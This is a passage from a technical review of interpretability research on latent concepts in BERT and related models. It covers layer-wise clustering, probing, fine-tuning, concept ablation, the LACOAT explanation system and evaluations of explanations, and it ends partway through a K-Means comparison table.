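Dalvi and colleagues found clusters of words that begin a sentence only near the end of the network. They found none at the embedding layer, even though BERT's input vectors have an explicit position component. They call this somewhat unexpected and don't explain it. The vectors for different words may differ much more than the vectors for different positions, which would lead the algorithm to group by word at the embedding layer.

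First-word clusters could appear late because of BERT's training objective. BERT-cased has to predict "The" at the start of a sentence and "the" elsewhere, so the vectors it predicts from must reflect where the sentence starts. If so, BERT-uncased should have far fewer first-word clusters in its last layers, because its vocabulary has only one "the".

### Word meaning with and without context

According to the abstract of the founding paper, lower layers mainly learn "shallow lexical concepts" while higher layers learn semantic relations. The WordNet and LIWC curves seem to contradict this, because both schemes classify words largely by meaning and both match best in the lower layers. The clusters that Dalvi and colleagues show from layers 1 to 3 also include plainly semantic groups, such as words for people and social relations, emotions, directions in space, and work.

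The two findings concern different kinds of meaning. WordNet and LIWC entries do not depend on the rest of the sentence, and neither do the vectors at the embedding layer. Sajjad and colleagues give this as the reason matches are high at the bottom, and say matches fall in later layers because the vectors take in context. Matches with the semantic tags rise in higher layers, and these tags do depend on the sentence. For example, "John" normally gets the tag for a person, but in "his name is John" it gets a tag for the literal use of a name. The claim that higher layers learn semantic relations therefore holds for meaning in context, while groups based on general word meaning are already present at the embedding layer.

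The fall in WordNet matches still has two possible explanations. BERT's upper layers may put less weight on word meaning and more on grammar. Or they may continue to group words by meaning, but according to the sense each word has in its sentence. If layer 12 grouped some occurrences of "chicken" with animals and others with food, for example, that would be a more accurate grouping by meaning than the one at the embedding layer, but a fixed word list could not record the difference.

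Repeating the WordNet comparison on a sense-labelled corpus, like the one Coenen and colleagues used, would help show whether the upper layers group words by sense. If they do, matches should stay high in those layers. The human annotation of layer 12 favours this reading, since most of its labels are semantic, although the annotators were told to look for meaning first.

### RoBERTa, XLNet, mBERT and ALBERT

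In nearly all the models that the two studies examined, spelling and context-free word meaning are strongest in the lower layers, and context-dependent categories are strongest in the higher layers, mostly layers 8 to 10 according to Sajjad and colleagues. In RoBERTa and XLNet, matches with the first word of the sentence increase with each layer until the last few, instead of appearing only at the end.

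The models differ most clearly in the last layers, where XLNet and mBERT lose many of their part-of-speech and chunking matches while BERT keeps most of its matches. Sajjad and colleagues cite a 2020 study of individual neurons, by some of the same researchers, that also found that BERT retains linguistic information deeper in the network than XLNet does.

Dalvi and colleagues attribute XLNet's drop to its training objective. The last layers have to prepare the model's predictions, and the clusters that help with this may not resemble any linguistic category. This explanation is plausible but untested here, and the objective can't be the whole explanation, because mBERT shows the drop even though it learned by filling in blanks, as BERT did. One difference from BERT is that mBERT chooses from a vocabulary with many more short fragments, so the clusters that help it make predictions may have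 less to do with grammar.

mBERT also has much higher peaks than BERT-uncased for part-of-speech and semantic tags, and a much lower one for LIWC. Sajjad and colleagues again point to the many training languages, which they think make grammatical categories more useful to the model than vocabulary lists. Heavier splitting may also explain the low LIWC match, because a word in fragments has no vector of its own at the embedding layer, where LIWC matches are usually highest.

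ALBERT is the exception to the pattern. It uses the same parameters in all twelve layers, while the other models have separate parameters for each layer. Its curves are flatter, and its last layers still contain clusters for all the categories in the comparison. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to the shared parameters. Layers that perform the same operation would plausibly specialise less, but ALBERT also differs from BERT in other ways. Comparing BERT with a version that differed only in sharing its parameters would better isolate the effect.

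### Clusters compared with probes

Probing studies had already suggested that BERT's layers process language in a particular order. In 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick proposed that BERT learns the steps of a classical language-processing system. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) summarizes this view as early layers processing syntax and later layers processing meaning.

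The cluster curves give this order little support. Context-free word meaning comes first, and then part-of-speech, chunking, CCG and semantic tags rise together. The closest sign of "syntax first" is that chunking and CCG matches decline somewhat towards the last layers, while name clusters keep increasing. The cluster results are closer to those of another set of probes from 2019, by Nelson Liu and colleagues. According to Sajjad and colleagues, those probes were most accurate on chunking and CCG tags at layers 7 and 8, close to where the clusters match these tags best.

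Probes and clusters can give different results for the same layer without either being wrong. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models, including BERT-base. Given the vector for "walked", for example, one probe had to identify the base word ("walk") and another the inflection (past tense). In BERT and similar models, linear probes identified the base word with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers, but their accuracy fell sharply with depth. Accuracy on inflection stayed near 90% to 100% in every layer.

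The first result fits the decline of clusters based on spelling and on general word meaning. It should be read with caution because the base-word probes had a selectivity close to zero, which Li and Subramani take to mean that surface cues explain most of the early accuracy. They add that predicting base words may simply be harder, since there are far more of them than inflections.

Probes can read tense and number from the lowest layers, even though few clusters there match part-of-speech tags. These results are compatible because a linear probe can put its weight on whichever of the 768 numbers in a word's vector carry tense, while the clustering distance counts all of them equally. If most of the distance between two words comes from their spelling or identity, the algorithm will group words by those, even if tense is easy to extract. A low count of part-of-speech clusters therefore does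 not mean that a layer lacks grammatical information.

One way to measure how much a property shapes the vectors is to reverse the probe and predict the vectors from the property. *Beyond Decodability* does this for BERT-uncased and several speech models, using known features of each word, such as its part of speech, its place in the syntax tree and its fixed word vector. It then leaves out one kind of feature and measures how much more of the variation goes unexplained. This puts grammar and vocabulary on a common scale, unlike the normalised cluster curves. In these tests, syntactic and lexical features each explained some variation that the other did not.

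Probing studies also find properties at different layers. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) studies phrases like "day to day". Its probes separated real examples from lookalikes and scrambled versions best in the late-middle layers, with layer 9 best for every scrambled order. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses probes to distinguish sentence patterns that differ in how the verb combines with its subject and objects. Accuracy was close to chance (25%) at layer 1, rose above 90% at layer 2, and stayed there. The results probably differ because lookalikes and scrambled phrases make a harder test, so the layer where a property "emerges" depends on the probe's task.

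Results for RoBERTa also fit poorly with the idea that each layer handles only one kind of information. *MoLEx* (2025) reports the familiar order of surface features, syntax and meaning, but also finds that layer 11 does well on almost every probe. Later layers seem to keep much of the information from earlier ones. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that studies of layers measure different things, from probe targets to the similarity between whole layers, which makes any single ordering hard to establish.

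### A recent case for "syntax first"

Liu and colleagues try to revive the older view without using probes. For each token in a paragraph, they measure the angle between its vector and every other vector. They call the token a magnet if these angles predict the lengths of the other vectors. A magnet is repelling if the vectors that point in a similar direction are short, and attracting if they are long. In the early layers of BERT and four other models, the repelling magnets are mostly function words such as "the" and "was".

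To see whether magnets matter, they trained one copy of BERT to tag parts of speech and another to judge whether film reviews are positive. They then replaced strong magnets in one layer with zeros, removing repelling magnets from layers 1 to 3 and attracting ones from layers 10 to 12. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of random tokens. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Layer | Tagging, magnets removed (%) | Tagging, random tokens removed (%) | Reviews, magnets removed (%) | Reviews, random tokens removed (%) |
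|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 |
| 12 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 90.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that early magnets matter for syntax and late ones for meaning. The layer 2 results support the claim about syntax well, since removing magnets there ruins tagging and hardly affects how well the model judges reviews. The layer 1 results are less convincing. With magnets removed there, the model judges only 61.1% of reviews correctly. Guessing would get about half right, so the model has lost most of its ability to judge reviews too.

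The experiment gives weaker evidence about syntax in the late layers. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy is 94.9% whether the magnets or random tokens are removed. The paper lists that figure as the unmodified accuracy for reviews, which suggests that the baselines for reviews and tagging are swapped and that 94.9% is the tagger's normal score. If so, the tagging model may have had almost no strong attracting magnets in those layers. The experiment would then have removed almost nothing, so the unchanged score would not show that late magnets are unimportant for syntax.

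The layer 2 result is compatible with the cluster curves, even though few clusters match grammatical tags that low in the network. Later layers may depend on how early layers process function words to group nouns, verbs and phrases. The founding study could not have detected this, because its filter removed function words before clustering.

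## Fine-tuned models and the link between concepts and predictions

Researchers can adapt BERT from filling in blanks to another task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, by adding a small classifier on top and continuing training on labelled examples. This *fine-tuning* can change the parameters of the whole network. Fine-tuned models are useful for studying latent concepts because each has one narrow, known task. Researchers can check whether the clusters shift towards the task's labels, and whether removing a concept changes the model's answer.

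### Clusters before and after fine-tuning

Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT on three tasks: sentiment classification with film-review sentences from SST-2, hate speech detection, and natural language inference with the MNLI dataset. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They ran the same training sentences through each model before and after fine-tuning and made 600 clusters per layer each time. They counted a cluster as surviving if at least 95% of its words matched a cluster in the other version.

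After fine-tuning on sentiment, many clusters in the lower layers still overlapped with those in the original model. The share of overlapping clusters fell with depth and reached zero near the top. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers still overlapped with the original. ALBERT's layers share their parameters, so training cannot adapt the top layers to sentiment without also changing the bottom ones.

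Even the lower layers changed a lot. At the embedding layer, the overlap was only 52% for BERT, 46% for XLM-R and 38% for ALBERT. Some of this loss may come from the method. The algorithm never undoes a merger, so a small shift in a few vectors can lead to different clusters later on. Durrani and colleagues also compared the layers of each original model with one another. The overlap reached 40% up to layer 5 but was below 10% in the higher layers. Upper-layer clusters therefore seldom closely match those of other layers even without fine-tuning, which makes the zero overlap at the top less striking. Adding a little random noise to the original vectors and clustering them again would show how much overlap to expect when nothing important has changed.

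The comparison with linguistic categories is more informative, since it does not require particular clusters to survive. These are the percentages of clusters that match each scheme, over the whole network:

| Scheme | BERT, before | BERT, after sentiment training | XLM-R, before | XLM-R, after sentiment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 17.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| Semantic tags | 23.5 | 17.0 | 22.6 | 18.0 |
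| Chunking | 27.3 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| CCG supertags | 20.6 | 15.1 | 17.9 | 15.2 |

ALBERT lost far more, with semantic-tag matches falling from 27.3% to 5.3% and CCG matches from 25.6% to 4.1%. BERT's losses were concentrated in the upper layers, where fewer than 5% of clusters still matched a part of speech.

Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. When Durrani and colleagues trained BERT on part-of-speech tagging instead, the matches rose from at most 23% in any layer to about 84%. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* reports similar figures at a 90% threshold for the last layer of models trained on tagging: 87% for BERT, 83% for RoBERTa and 86% for XLM-R. Some of the remaining clusters combined words such as "Sweden" and "Swedish", so a little grouping by meaning persisted even after fine-tuning on a purely grammatical task.

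Durrani and colleagues conclude that part of speech matters for predicting missing words but is not critical for judging sentiment. The clusters support only the narrower claim that sentiment accounts for more of the distance between vectors than it did before fine-tuning. A probe might still detect part of speech in those vectors. Probing studies disagree about whether fine-tuning reduces linguistic knowledge, and cluster counts cannot settle the question. Durrani and colleagues mention two such studies from 2020 in which fine-tuning changed the upper layers but the model kept its linguistic knowledge, and an earlier one of their own in which that knowledge declined in the last layers.

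### Polarity concepts

Durrani and colleagues compared the clusters with the task's labels to see what had replaced the grammatical clusters. They call a cluster positive if at least 95% of its word occurrences come from sentences labelled positive, and negative if at least 95% come from sentences labelled negative. These one-sided clusters are *polarity concepts*, and all other clusters are neutral. For hate speech, they used the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" in the same way.

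The original models had only neutral clusters. After fine-tuning for sentiment, polarity concepts appeared in the final layers of BERT and XLM-R, and from layer 3 onwards in ALBERT. Most of those in BERT's last two layers were negative, while ALBERT had more positive ones. Durrani and colleagues tested whether this imbalance would bias the predictions by running all three models on 37,000 random sentences. BERT classified 69.5% of them as negative, XLM-R 67.4% and ALBERT 64.4%. The order fits the hypothesis, but the differences are small, there are only three models, and the researchers do not claim to have found a bias.

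A cluster can become one-sided in two ways. Words like "dreadful" occur mostly in negative reviews, so a cluster of them will be negative regardless of what the model has learned. But a fine-tuned model may also encode its prediction for a sentence in the vectors of all the words in it. The vector for "film" in a positive review would then lie far from the vector for "film" in a negative one, and a positive cluster could consist largely of ordinary words from positive reviews. The definition covers both cases because it depends on the label of the sentence, not the meaning of the word.

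The counts in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* suggest that vocabulary explains only part of the link between clusters and sentiment. In a BERT model trained on longer film reviews, with 400 clusters per layer and a 90% threshold, 49 clusters were already negative at the embedding layer. Vectors there contain no context, so these clusters must reflect vocabulary. By layer 12 there were 230 negative and 81 positive clusters, and most of that increase must come from context or from changes that training made to the vectors.

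### Putting a word in front of a sentence

Durrani and colleagues then tested whether the words in polarity concepts affect predictions. They took sentences that the model had classified as negative, put a word from a positive concept at the front, and ran the model again. If C is the concept and S the set of sentences, the *flipping accuracy* is

(number of word–sentence pairs in which the prediction flips) / (|C| × |S|)

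A concept with 20 words and 100 sentences gives 2,000 new sentences. If the model changes its answer on 880 of them, the flipping accuracy is 44%. Durrani and colleagues used a small held-out set to find the most strongly polarised concepts, then reported averages on the test set for the top five in each class. This table gives the range over layers 10 to 12, in per cent:

| Direction of the flip | BERT | XLM-R | ALBERT |
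|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | 41.2 to 43.6 | 41.7 to 43.0 | 69.2 to 77.2 |
| Negative to positive | 41.0 to 44.7 | 29.7 to 33.7 | 69.6 to 74.2 |
| Non-toxic to toxic | 41.5 to 65.2 | 38.9 to 69.0 | 65.4 to 91.5 |
| Toxic to non-toxic | 6.7 to 11.2 | 7.2 to 9.6 | 0 |

They conclude that the models "are fragile and heavily rely on lexical triggers". This is plausible for sentiment. A single out-of-place word changed BERT's answer in more than 40% of cases, while a person would probably still recognise the praise in a glowing review with "dreadful" added to the start.

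The hate speech results are weaker evidence of fragility. The toxic concepts contain racial slurs, and adding a slur to a harmless sentence can make it hateful, in which case the model should change its prediction. Adding a friendly word to a hateful sentence does not make it harmless, so the low figures in the other direction are also desirable. Asking people to label the altered sentences would separate the model's mistakes from its correct changes.

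Durrani and colleagues report no control with random words. Adding any word to the front of a sentence makes it ungrammatical, which alone may flip some predictions. ALBERT's high figures could mean that it depends more on emotional words, as Durrani and colleagues think, or that any added word disturbs it more easily. Repeating the test with neutral words such as "table" would show which explanation is right.

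One could test whether the clusters add anything by repeating the experiment with positive words from an ordinary sentiment dictionary. If these words flipped predictions just as often, the experiment would only confirm that sentiment models react to sentiment words, and finding the words by clustering would have had no advantage. Choosing the top five concepts also makes the reported figures higher than those for a typical polarity concept.

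Another limitation of the test is that a new word in the input changes the vectors in every layer and at every position. A flipped prediction therefore shows that the word matters, but not that the model uses the group of vectors in which the algorithm placed the word. Testing whether the model uses that group requires changing the vectors directly.

### Why natural language inference looked different

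On MNLI, Durrani and colleagues found no clusters associated with particular task labels. They suggest that sentiment and hate speech often depend on single words, whereas inference depends on how two sentences relate. "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is running" but is consistent with "The man is in bed", so the word "asleep" alone does not indicate any of the three labels. They add that the relevant units may be phrases, which a method based on single words cannot find.

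*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, a later paper, also covers MNLI, with 400 clusters and a 90% threshold. In the last layer, a single label dominated 82% of RoBERTa's clusters, 58% of XLM-R's and none of BERT's. Task complexity cannot fully explain these results, because the task was the same for all three models.

The new clusters may be due to a difference in method. Durrani and colleagues describe only clusters of words, while the later study also clusters the *classification token*, a special token whose final vector the model's classifier uses to choose a label. This vector has to reflect the relation between the two sentences, even if no word's vector does.

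BERT's zero is still hard to explain. The study's fine-tuned BERT scored 84.0% on MNLI, where guessing would get about a third right, and XLM-R scored only 84.5%. BERT's classification vectors must therefore separate the labels somehow, although the study suggests that BERT may not have captured the task. Perhaps, as with tense in the lower layers, the difference lies in a few directions that contribute little to the overall distance. The zero could also be an error, because the same appendix has other mistakes in its table on matching MNLI vectors to clusters. RoBERTa's score there is lower for having the right cluster in its top two guesses than for having it first, which is impossible, and several columns repeat the figures for toxicity. Either way, a lack of label clusters is poor evidence that a model has not learned a task.

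### LACOAT: explaining one prediction

Clusters can also help explain a single prediction. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* describes a system for this, LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), which has four modules. Suppose a fine-tuned BERT classifies this invented review as positive: "The plot drags, but the cast is a delight."

ConceptDiscoverer runs beforehand and clusters the vectors of the training reviews with the usual Ward procedure, separately for each layer. It leaves out words seen fewer than five times and keeps 20 random occurrences of every other word, along with every classification token. It makes 400 clusters for film reviews.

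**PredictionAttributor** then finds the parts of the new review that contributed most to the prediction. It uses integrated gradients, a standard method that starts from a vector of zeros, moves towards the real vector in 500 small steps, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. LACOAT keeps the highest-scoring tokens until they account for half of the total. If "delight" had 35% of the total and "drags" had 20%, it would keep both. In the last layer of a sentence classifier, nearly all the attribution goes to the classification token, because the output is computed from it.

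**ConceptMapper**, a logistic regression classifier trained to predict cluster numbers from the training vectors, assigns each chosen vector to a cluster. At a low layer, it might place "delight" in a cluster of nouns for pleasure. At the last layer, it assigns the classification token to a cluster of other classification tokens, each representing a whole training sentence. The explanation is then a group of training sentences that the model represents similarly to the one being explained, perhaps sentences that praise the acting.

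PlausiFyer gives ChatGPT the review and the contents of the cluster, such as five randomly chosen sentences, and asks for a short description of what they have in common. The prompt leaves out the model's prediction. When the researchers included it, ChatGPT wrote an explanation that connected the review, the cluster and the prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

The explanations change from layer to layer. For one negative review, the cluster at RoBERTa's embedding layer consisted of comparatives and superlatives, both favourable and unfavourable. The cluster at layer 6 contained negative adjectives and adverbs, and the one at layer 12 consisted of whole sentences with a similar opinion.

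LACOAT may be most useful when a model is wrong. BERT classified one negative review as positive, apparently because it did not capture the meaning of "laughing stock". The cluster behind this prediction mixed praise with complaints, which could warn a user not to trust it. In another case, RoBERTa classified a friendly comment with religious terms as toxic, and the cluster behind the prediction was full of insults. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate religion with toxicity. The cluster cannot confirm this, but a user could test it by replacing the religious terms and seeing whether the prediction changes.

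### How accurate the modules are

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a prediction, so the researchers tested the modules indirectly. For PredictionAttributor, they checked whether the most important token belonged to a cluster dominated by the predicted label. In BERT's last layer, it did for 99.3% of the training reviews. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier bases its answer on the classification token, and after training these tokens' vectors differ mainly by label.

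ConceptMapper had the harder task of picking the right cluster, out of 400, for vectors from the tenth of the data held out of its training. At the embedding layer it was always right. In BERT's last layer it chose the right cluster for only 68.2% of the film-review vectors, though the right one was among its top five guesses for 94.2%. For XLM-R the first guess was right just 55.3% of the time. The researchers think the last layer is so crowded that neighbouring clusters are hard to tell apart. Users see only the first guess, so in nearly a third of cases with BERT they may see a neighbour of the cluster the clustering algorithm would have chosen. This matters little if both clusters contain praise for actors, but it makes the finer details less reliable.

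### Removing a concept from a vector

Concept ablation tests directly whether a concept affects the output. The researcher represents the concept by a vector v, usually the average of the cluster's members (its *centroid*), removes v from the representation h, and lets the model continue from there. LACOAT simply subtracts the centroid:

h − v

In Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, a later project that shares two researchers with LACOAT, the removal is an orthogonal projection:

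h − (h·v / |v|²) v

Here h·v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors, and |v|² is the squared length of v. The fraction measures how much of v there is in h. The formula removes that amount, which leaves a vector at a right angle to v, with no part in v's direction. The length of v doesn't affect a projection, whereas subtraction removes more if v is longer.

If h = (5, 5) and v = (4, 2), then h·v is 30 and |v|² is 20, so the projection removes 1.5 times v, or (6, 3). The table shows the results for two invented classifiers that output "positive" if their score is above zero. The last row shows the result of subtracting (−2, 4), which is as long as v but perpendicular to it.

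| Operation | Resulting vector (x, y) | Classifier A: 2x + y | Classifier B: x − 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 15 | −5 |
| Subtract v | (1, 3) | 5 | −5 |
| Project out v | (−1, 2) | 0 | −5 |
| Subtract (−2, 4) | (7, 1) | 15 | 5 |

Classifier A depends entirely on the direction of v. Subtraction lowers its score without changing its answer, while projection reduces the score to zero. Classifier B does not use this direction. The concept is just as present in h, and clustering would find it just as easily, but removing it has no effect on B. Only the unrelated vector changes B's answer, so a change in output after an arbitrary edit is not evidence about the concept.

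### What the LACOAT ablation shows

The LACOAT researchers tested three RoBERTa models. For each prediction, they subtracted the centroid of the most important concept from the last-layer vector of the classification token. As a control, they subtracted five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results.

| Task | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, concept subtracted (%) | Predictions changed, concept (%) | Predictions changed, random (%) |
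|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3 | 55.9 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Toxicity | 91.6 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 0.1 |
| MNLI | 87.7 | 82.1 | 8.8 | 0.6 |

The researchers conclude from the very large difference from the control that the concepts play a crucial role in the model's decisions, but the control is too weak. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, typically with a cosine of about 0.04, so subtracting it barely changes the information the classifier uses. The centroid is the average of vectors that closely resemble h, so subtracting it may remove most of h, including information unrelated to the concept.

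The results for sentiment and toxicity fit this explanation. With two labels, random guessing would be right half the time and would change about half of the predictions, which is close to what happened. MNLI fits less well. It has three labels, so losing most of the vector should have brought accuracy down towards a third. The researchers suspect that the information for inference is spread over several concepts.

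A cluster's centroid can also combine a specific concept with a label. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters are each dominated by a single label, so the centroid of a cluster of reviews that praise the acting points towards "positive" as well as "acting". If removing this centroid changes the prediction, the "positive" part alone may be the reason. One could test this by removing the centroid of another positive cluster, such as one about the music. If both removals have the same effect, the model is using the label, and the more specific description in the explanation adds nothing.

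Projection removes less of the vector, but it has a related problem. The vectors lie in a narrow cone, as Ethayarajh found, so the centroids of unrelated clusters point in similar directions. Projecting out one centroid therefore also removes what it shares with the others. Subtracting the average of all vectors before computing v would reduce this problem, and the centroid of an unrelated cluster would be a better control than a random vector. Yu and colleagues also measure the change in the model's confidence, which can reveal effects too small to change the predicted label, though they use it mainly to compare clustering algorithms.

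### Controls from amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already developed stricter controls for properties with known labels. They trained a linear probe to predict a property such as part of speech from BERT's last layer, projected out the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors.

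One control removes the same number of random directions to measure how much damage any removal of that size would cause. Another gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains the last step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the procedure must have removed other useful information too.

BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal, on sentences in which the words were visible:

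| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Syntactic relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

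The broad parts of speech are the clearest case of a property that BERT uses. Removing this information lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 for removing random directions, and accuracy recovered fully when the labels were given back to the model. The evidence is much weaker for syntactic relations, such as subject or object, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions, and random removal lowered accuracy almost as much. Giving back the labels restored accuracy only to 73.8%.

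Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could accurately predict where a phrase starts, yet removing that information from BERT did not hurt word prediction at all. They suggest that BERT may use the information in an earlier layer and no longer need it at the end. When they masked the words, as in BERT's own training, removal lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much removing a property hurt word prediction. A clean cluster in BERT's last layer may also have no effect on its predictions, so both probes and clusters need to be checked with removal tests.

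*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) addresses the problem of removing too much. It hypothesizes that two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, remove a property more precisely than repeated probing does. If so, the damage they cause should exceed that of random removal by a wider margin, and restoring the labels should repair that damage more completely.

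LACOAT has a version of the random control but doesn't test recovery. After ablating a cluster, one could give the model back only the cluster's identity and see whether the model's accuracy returns. Training a new probe to recognise members of the cluster after the ablation would also help check that the concept is gone.

Removal can show only that a model needs some information. Barez and colleagues contrast it with activation patching, which tests whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour. The researcher copies the relevant part of one input's representation into another's and checks whether the output changes to match. In a sentiment model, for example, one could take the representation of a negative review and replace its component along a positive concept with the same component from a positive review. A switch to "positive" would be better evidence than a drop to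 chance accuracy after removal, because damage alone would not usually shift the output towards a chosen answer.

### Can people use the explanations?

A concept may affect the prediction without helping anyone to understand it. In a human study of LACOAT, four annotators judged explanations for 50 predictions, 28 of them correct and 22 incorrect. These are the combined answers:

| Question | Result |
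|---|---|
| Is the concept related to the input? | yes 48, no 2 |
| Does the concept help you understand the prediction? | helps 44, neutral 6, hinders 0 |
| Does ChatGPT's text help you understand it? | helps 17, neutral 29, hinders 4 |
| Does the text describe the concept accurately? | yes 22, no 28 |
| Is the text relevant to the task? | yes 23, no 27 |

The annotators found the raw clusters much more helpful than the text ChatGPT wrote to make them readable. When the prediction was wrong, the text helped in only 1 of 22 cases. ChatGPT often replied that the cluster and the input had nothing in common. Most annotators saw this as a hindrance, though it could have been a useful warning.

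In a separate comparison, four evaluators ranked LACOAT against integrated gradients and Cockatiel, another concept-based method. In the combined ranking, LACOAT came first or tied for first on 89% of the samples. However, the evaluators saw LACOAT's explanations for three layers and only one layer for each of the other methods.

These answers record whether people felt they understood. A stricter test is whether they can predict what the model will do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, ran such a test on their own system, ECO-Concept, and three others. They argue that methods that look for concepts in an already trained model, in which they include the work of Dalvi and colleagues, cannot guarantee that the model uses those concepts. ECO-Concept instead learns 20 concepts during training and computes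 its prediction as a weighted sum of them. The concepts therefore affect the prediction by design, but they explain a new model rather than an existing one.

To check that the concepts made sense, the researchers used an intruder test with four pieces of text, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Participants were right 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept, depending on the dataset, and 35% to 75% with ProtoTEx, which had the lowest average of the four systems. Participants then tried to predict the models' outputs:

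| Explanation | Beer reviews (%) | News topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0 | 78.3 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7 | 83.3 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3 | 86.7 |

All four systems improved people's predictions. Which system helped most is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 60 answers per system, which would mean ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one answer on beer reviews and two on news. People's confidence hardly rose, and on beer reviews it was slightly lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

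Sun and colleagues gave participants an explanation of the same output they had to predict. If the explanation mentions a pleasant taste, a participant can guess that the model predicted a positive rating without learning anything about how the model works. Giving explanations for some reviews and then asking participants to predict the output for others would prevent this. The study shows that people can follow automatically extracted concepts in general. None of the four systems uses Ward clustering, however, so the study doesn't test how well people would follow BERT's clusters.

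Human studies are expensive, so *ConSim* (2025) proposes replacing the participants with a language model. This model receives a description of the task, examples and concepts, and then predicts the studied model's answers on new inputs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended this work and found that explanations usually improved the language model's predictions only slightly. They hypothesize that the language model mostly solves the task itself, but do not claim to have shown that it ignores the explanations.

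In the tests, the studied model got half of the inputs wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, the simulator scored above 70% when given only the task description and class names. One task was to decide whether a short biography described a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. One method described the concept for dentists with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". The average score was 71.2% with both methods.

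Hiding the class names does not solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced them with neutral labels, a trivial method whose only "concepts" were the class names beat all the real methods, because it revealed to the simulator which label stood for which class. They recommend including such a baseline and using more cases that the studied model gets wrong. This advice would also apply to a human test of LACOAT, since people who can already judge a film review need no explanation to predict the answers of a model that is right 95% of the time.

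## Other algorithms and larger models

Ward clustering needs so much memory that the 2022 studies could only cluster a few hundred thousand occurrences at a time. Hawasly and colleagues looked for a less computationally demanding algorithm in 2024, and two later projects replaced clustering with small neural networks that learn the groups. All three projects still treat a concept as a group of similar vectors, so their results also help show how much the groups depend on the algorithm.

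### K-Means

K-Means starts with K points, called centres, and repeats two steps. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It stops when the centres no longer move. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of vectors.

The five invented occurrences from the Ward example show how this works. Suppose K = 2 and the centres start at "9.6 percent" (0, 0) and "9.6 billion" (4, 0). In the first round, "tallest" at (20, 0) joins the two sums of money, because (4, 0) is the nearer centre. The average of these three, about (9.3, 0.7), becomes their new centre. The sums of money are now closer to the percentages' centre, so in the second round they join that cluster and "tallest" is left in its own. Ward clustering gives the same result for K = 2, but it could not have undone a bad first merge.

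K-Means can get stuck in a poor grouping if its starting centres are unlucky. With K = 3 and centres starting at "9.6 percent", "2.4 percent" and "tallest", it pairs "9.6 percent" with "9.6 billion" and "2.4 percent" with "2.4 billion", and further steps change nothing. This groups the numbers by their digits instead of their use and gives a total spread of 16, whereas dividing them into percentages and money would give 4. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several random starts (Hawasly and colleagues used ten) and keep the grouping with the least spread.

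### Alignment and coverage

Nobody knows the correct list of BERT's concepts, so Hawasly and colleagues compared the algorithms on models whose concepts they could roughly predict. They fine-tuned copies of BERT to assign part-of-speech tags, semantic tags or CCG supertags. This training pushes the vectors of words with different tags apart, so a good algorithm should recover the tags from the vectors.

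They used the alignment test with a 95% threshold and considered only clusters with more than five different words. Since any number of clusters can match the same tag, they added a second measure, *coverage*, which is the share of tags that at least one cluster matches, and averaged the two:

score = ½ × (aligned clusters / all clusters) + ½ × (covered tags / all tags)

These are the results for the last layer:

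| Tags | Algorithm | Occurrences | Clusters aligned (%) | Tags covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Ward | 245,000 | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| Part of speech | K-Means | 245,000 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
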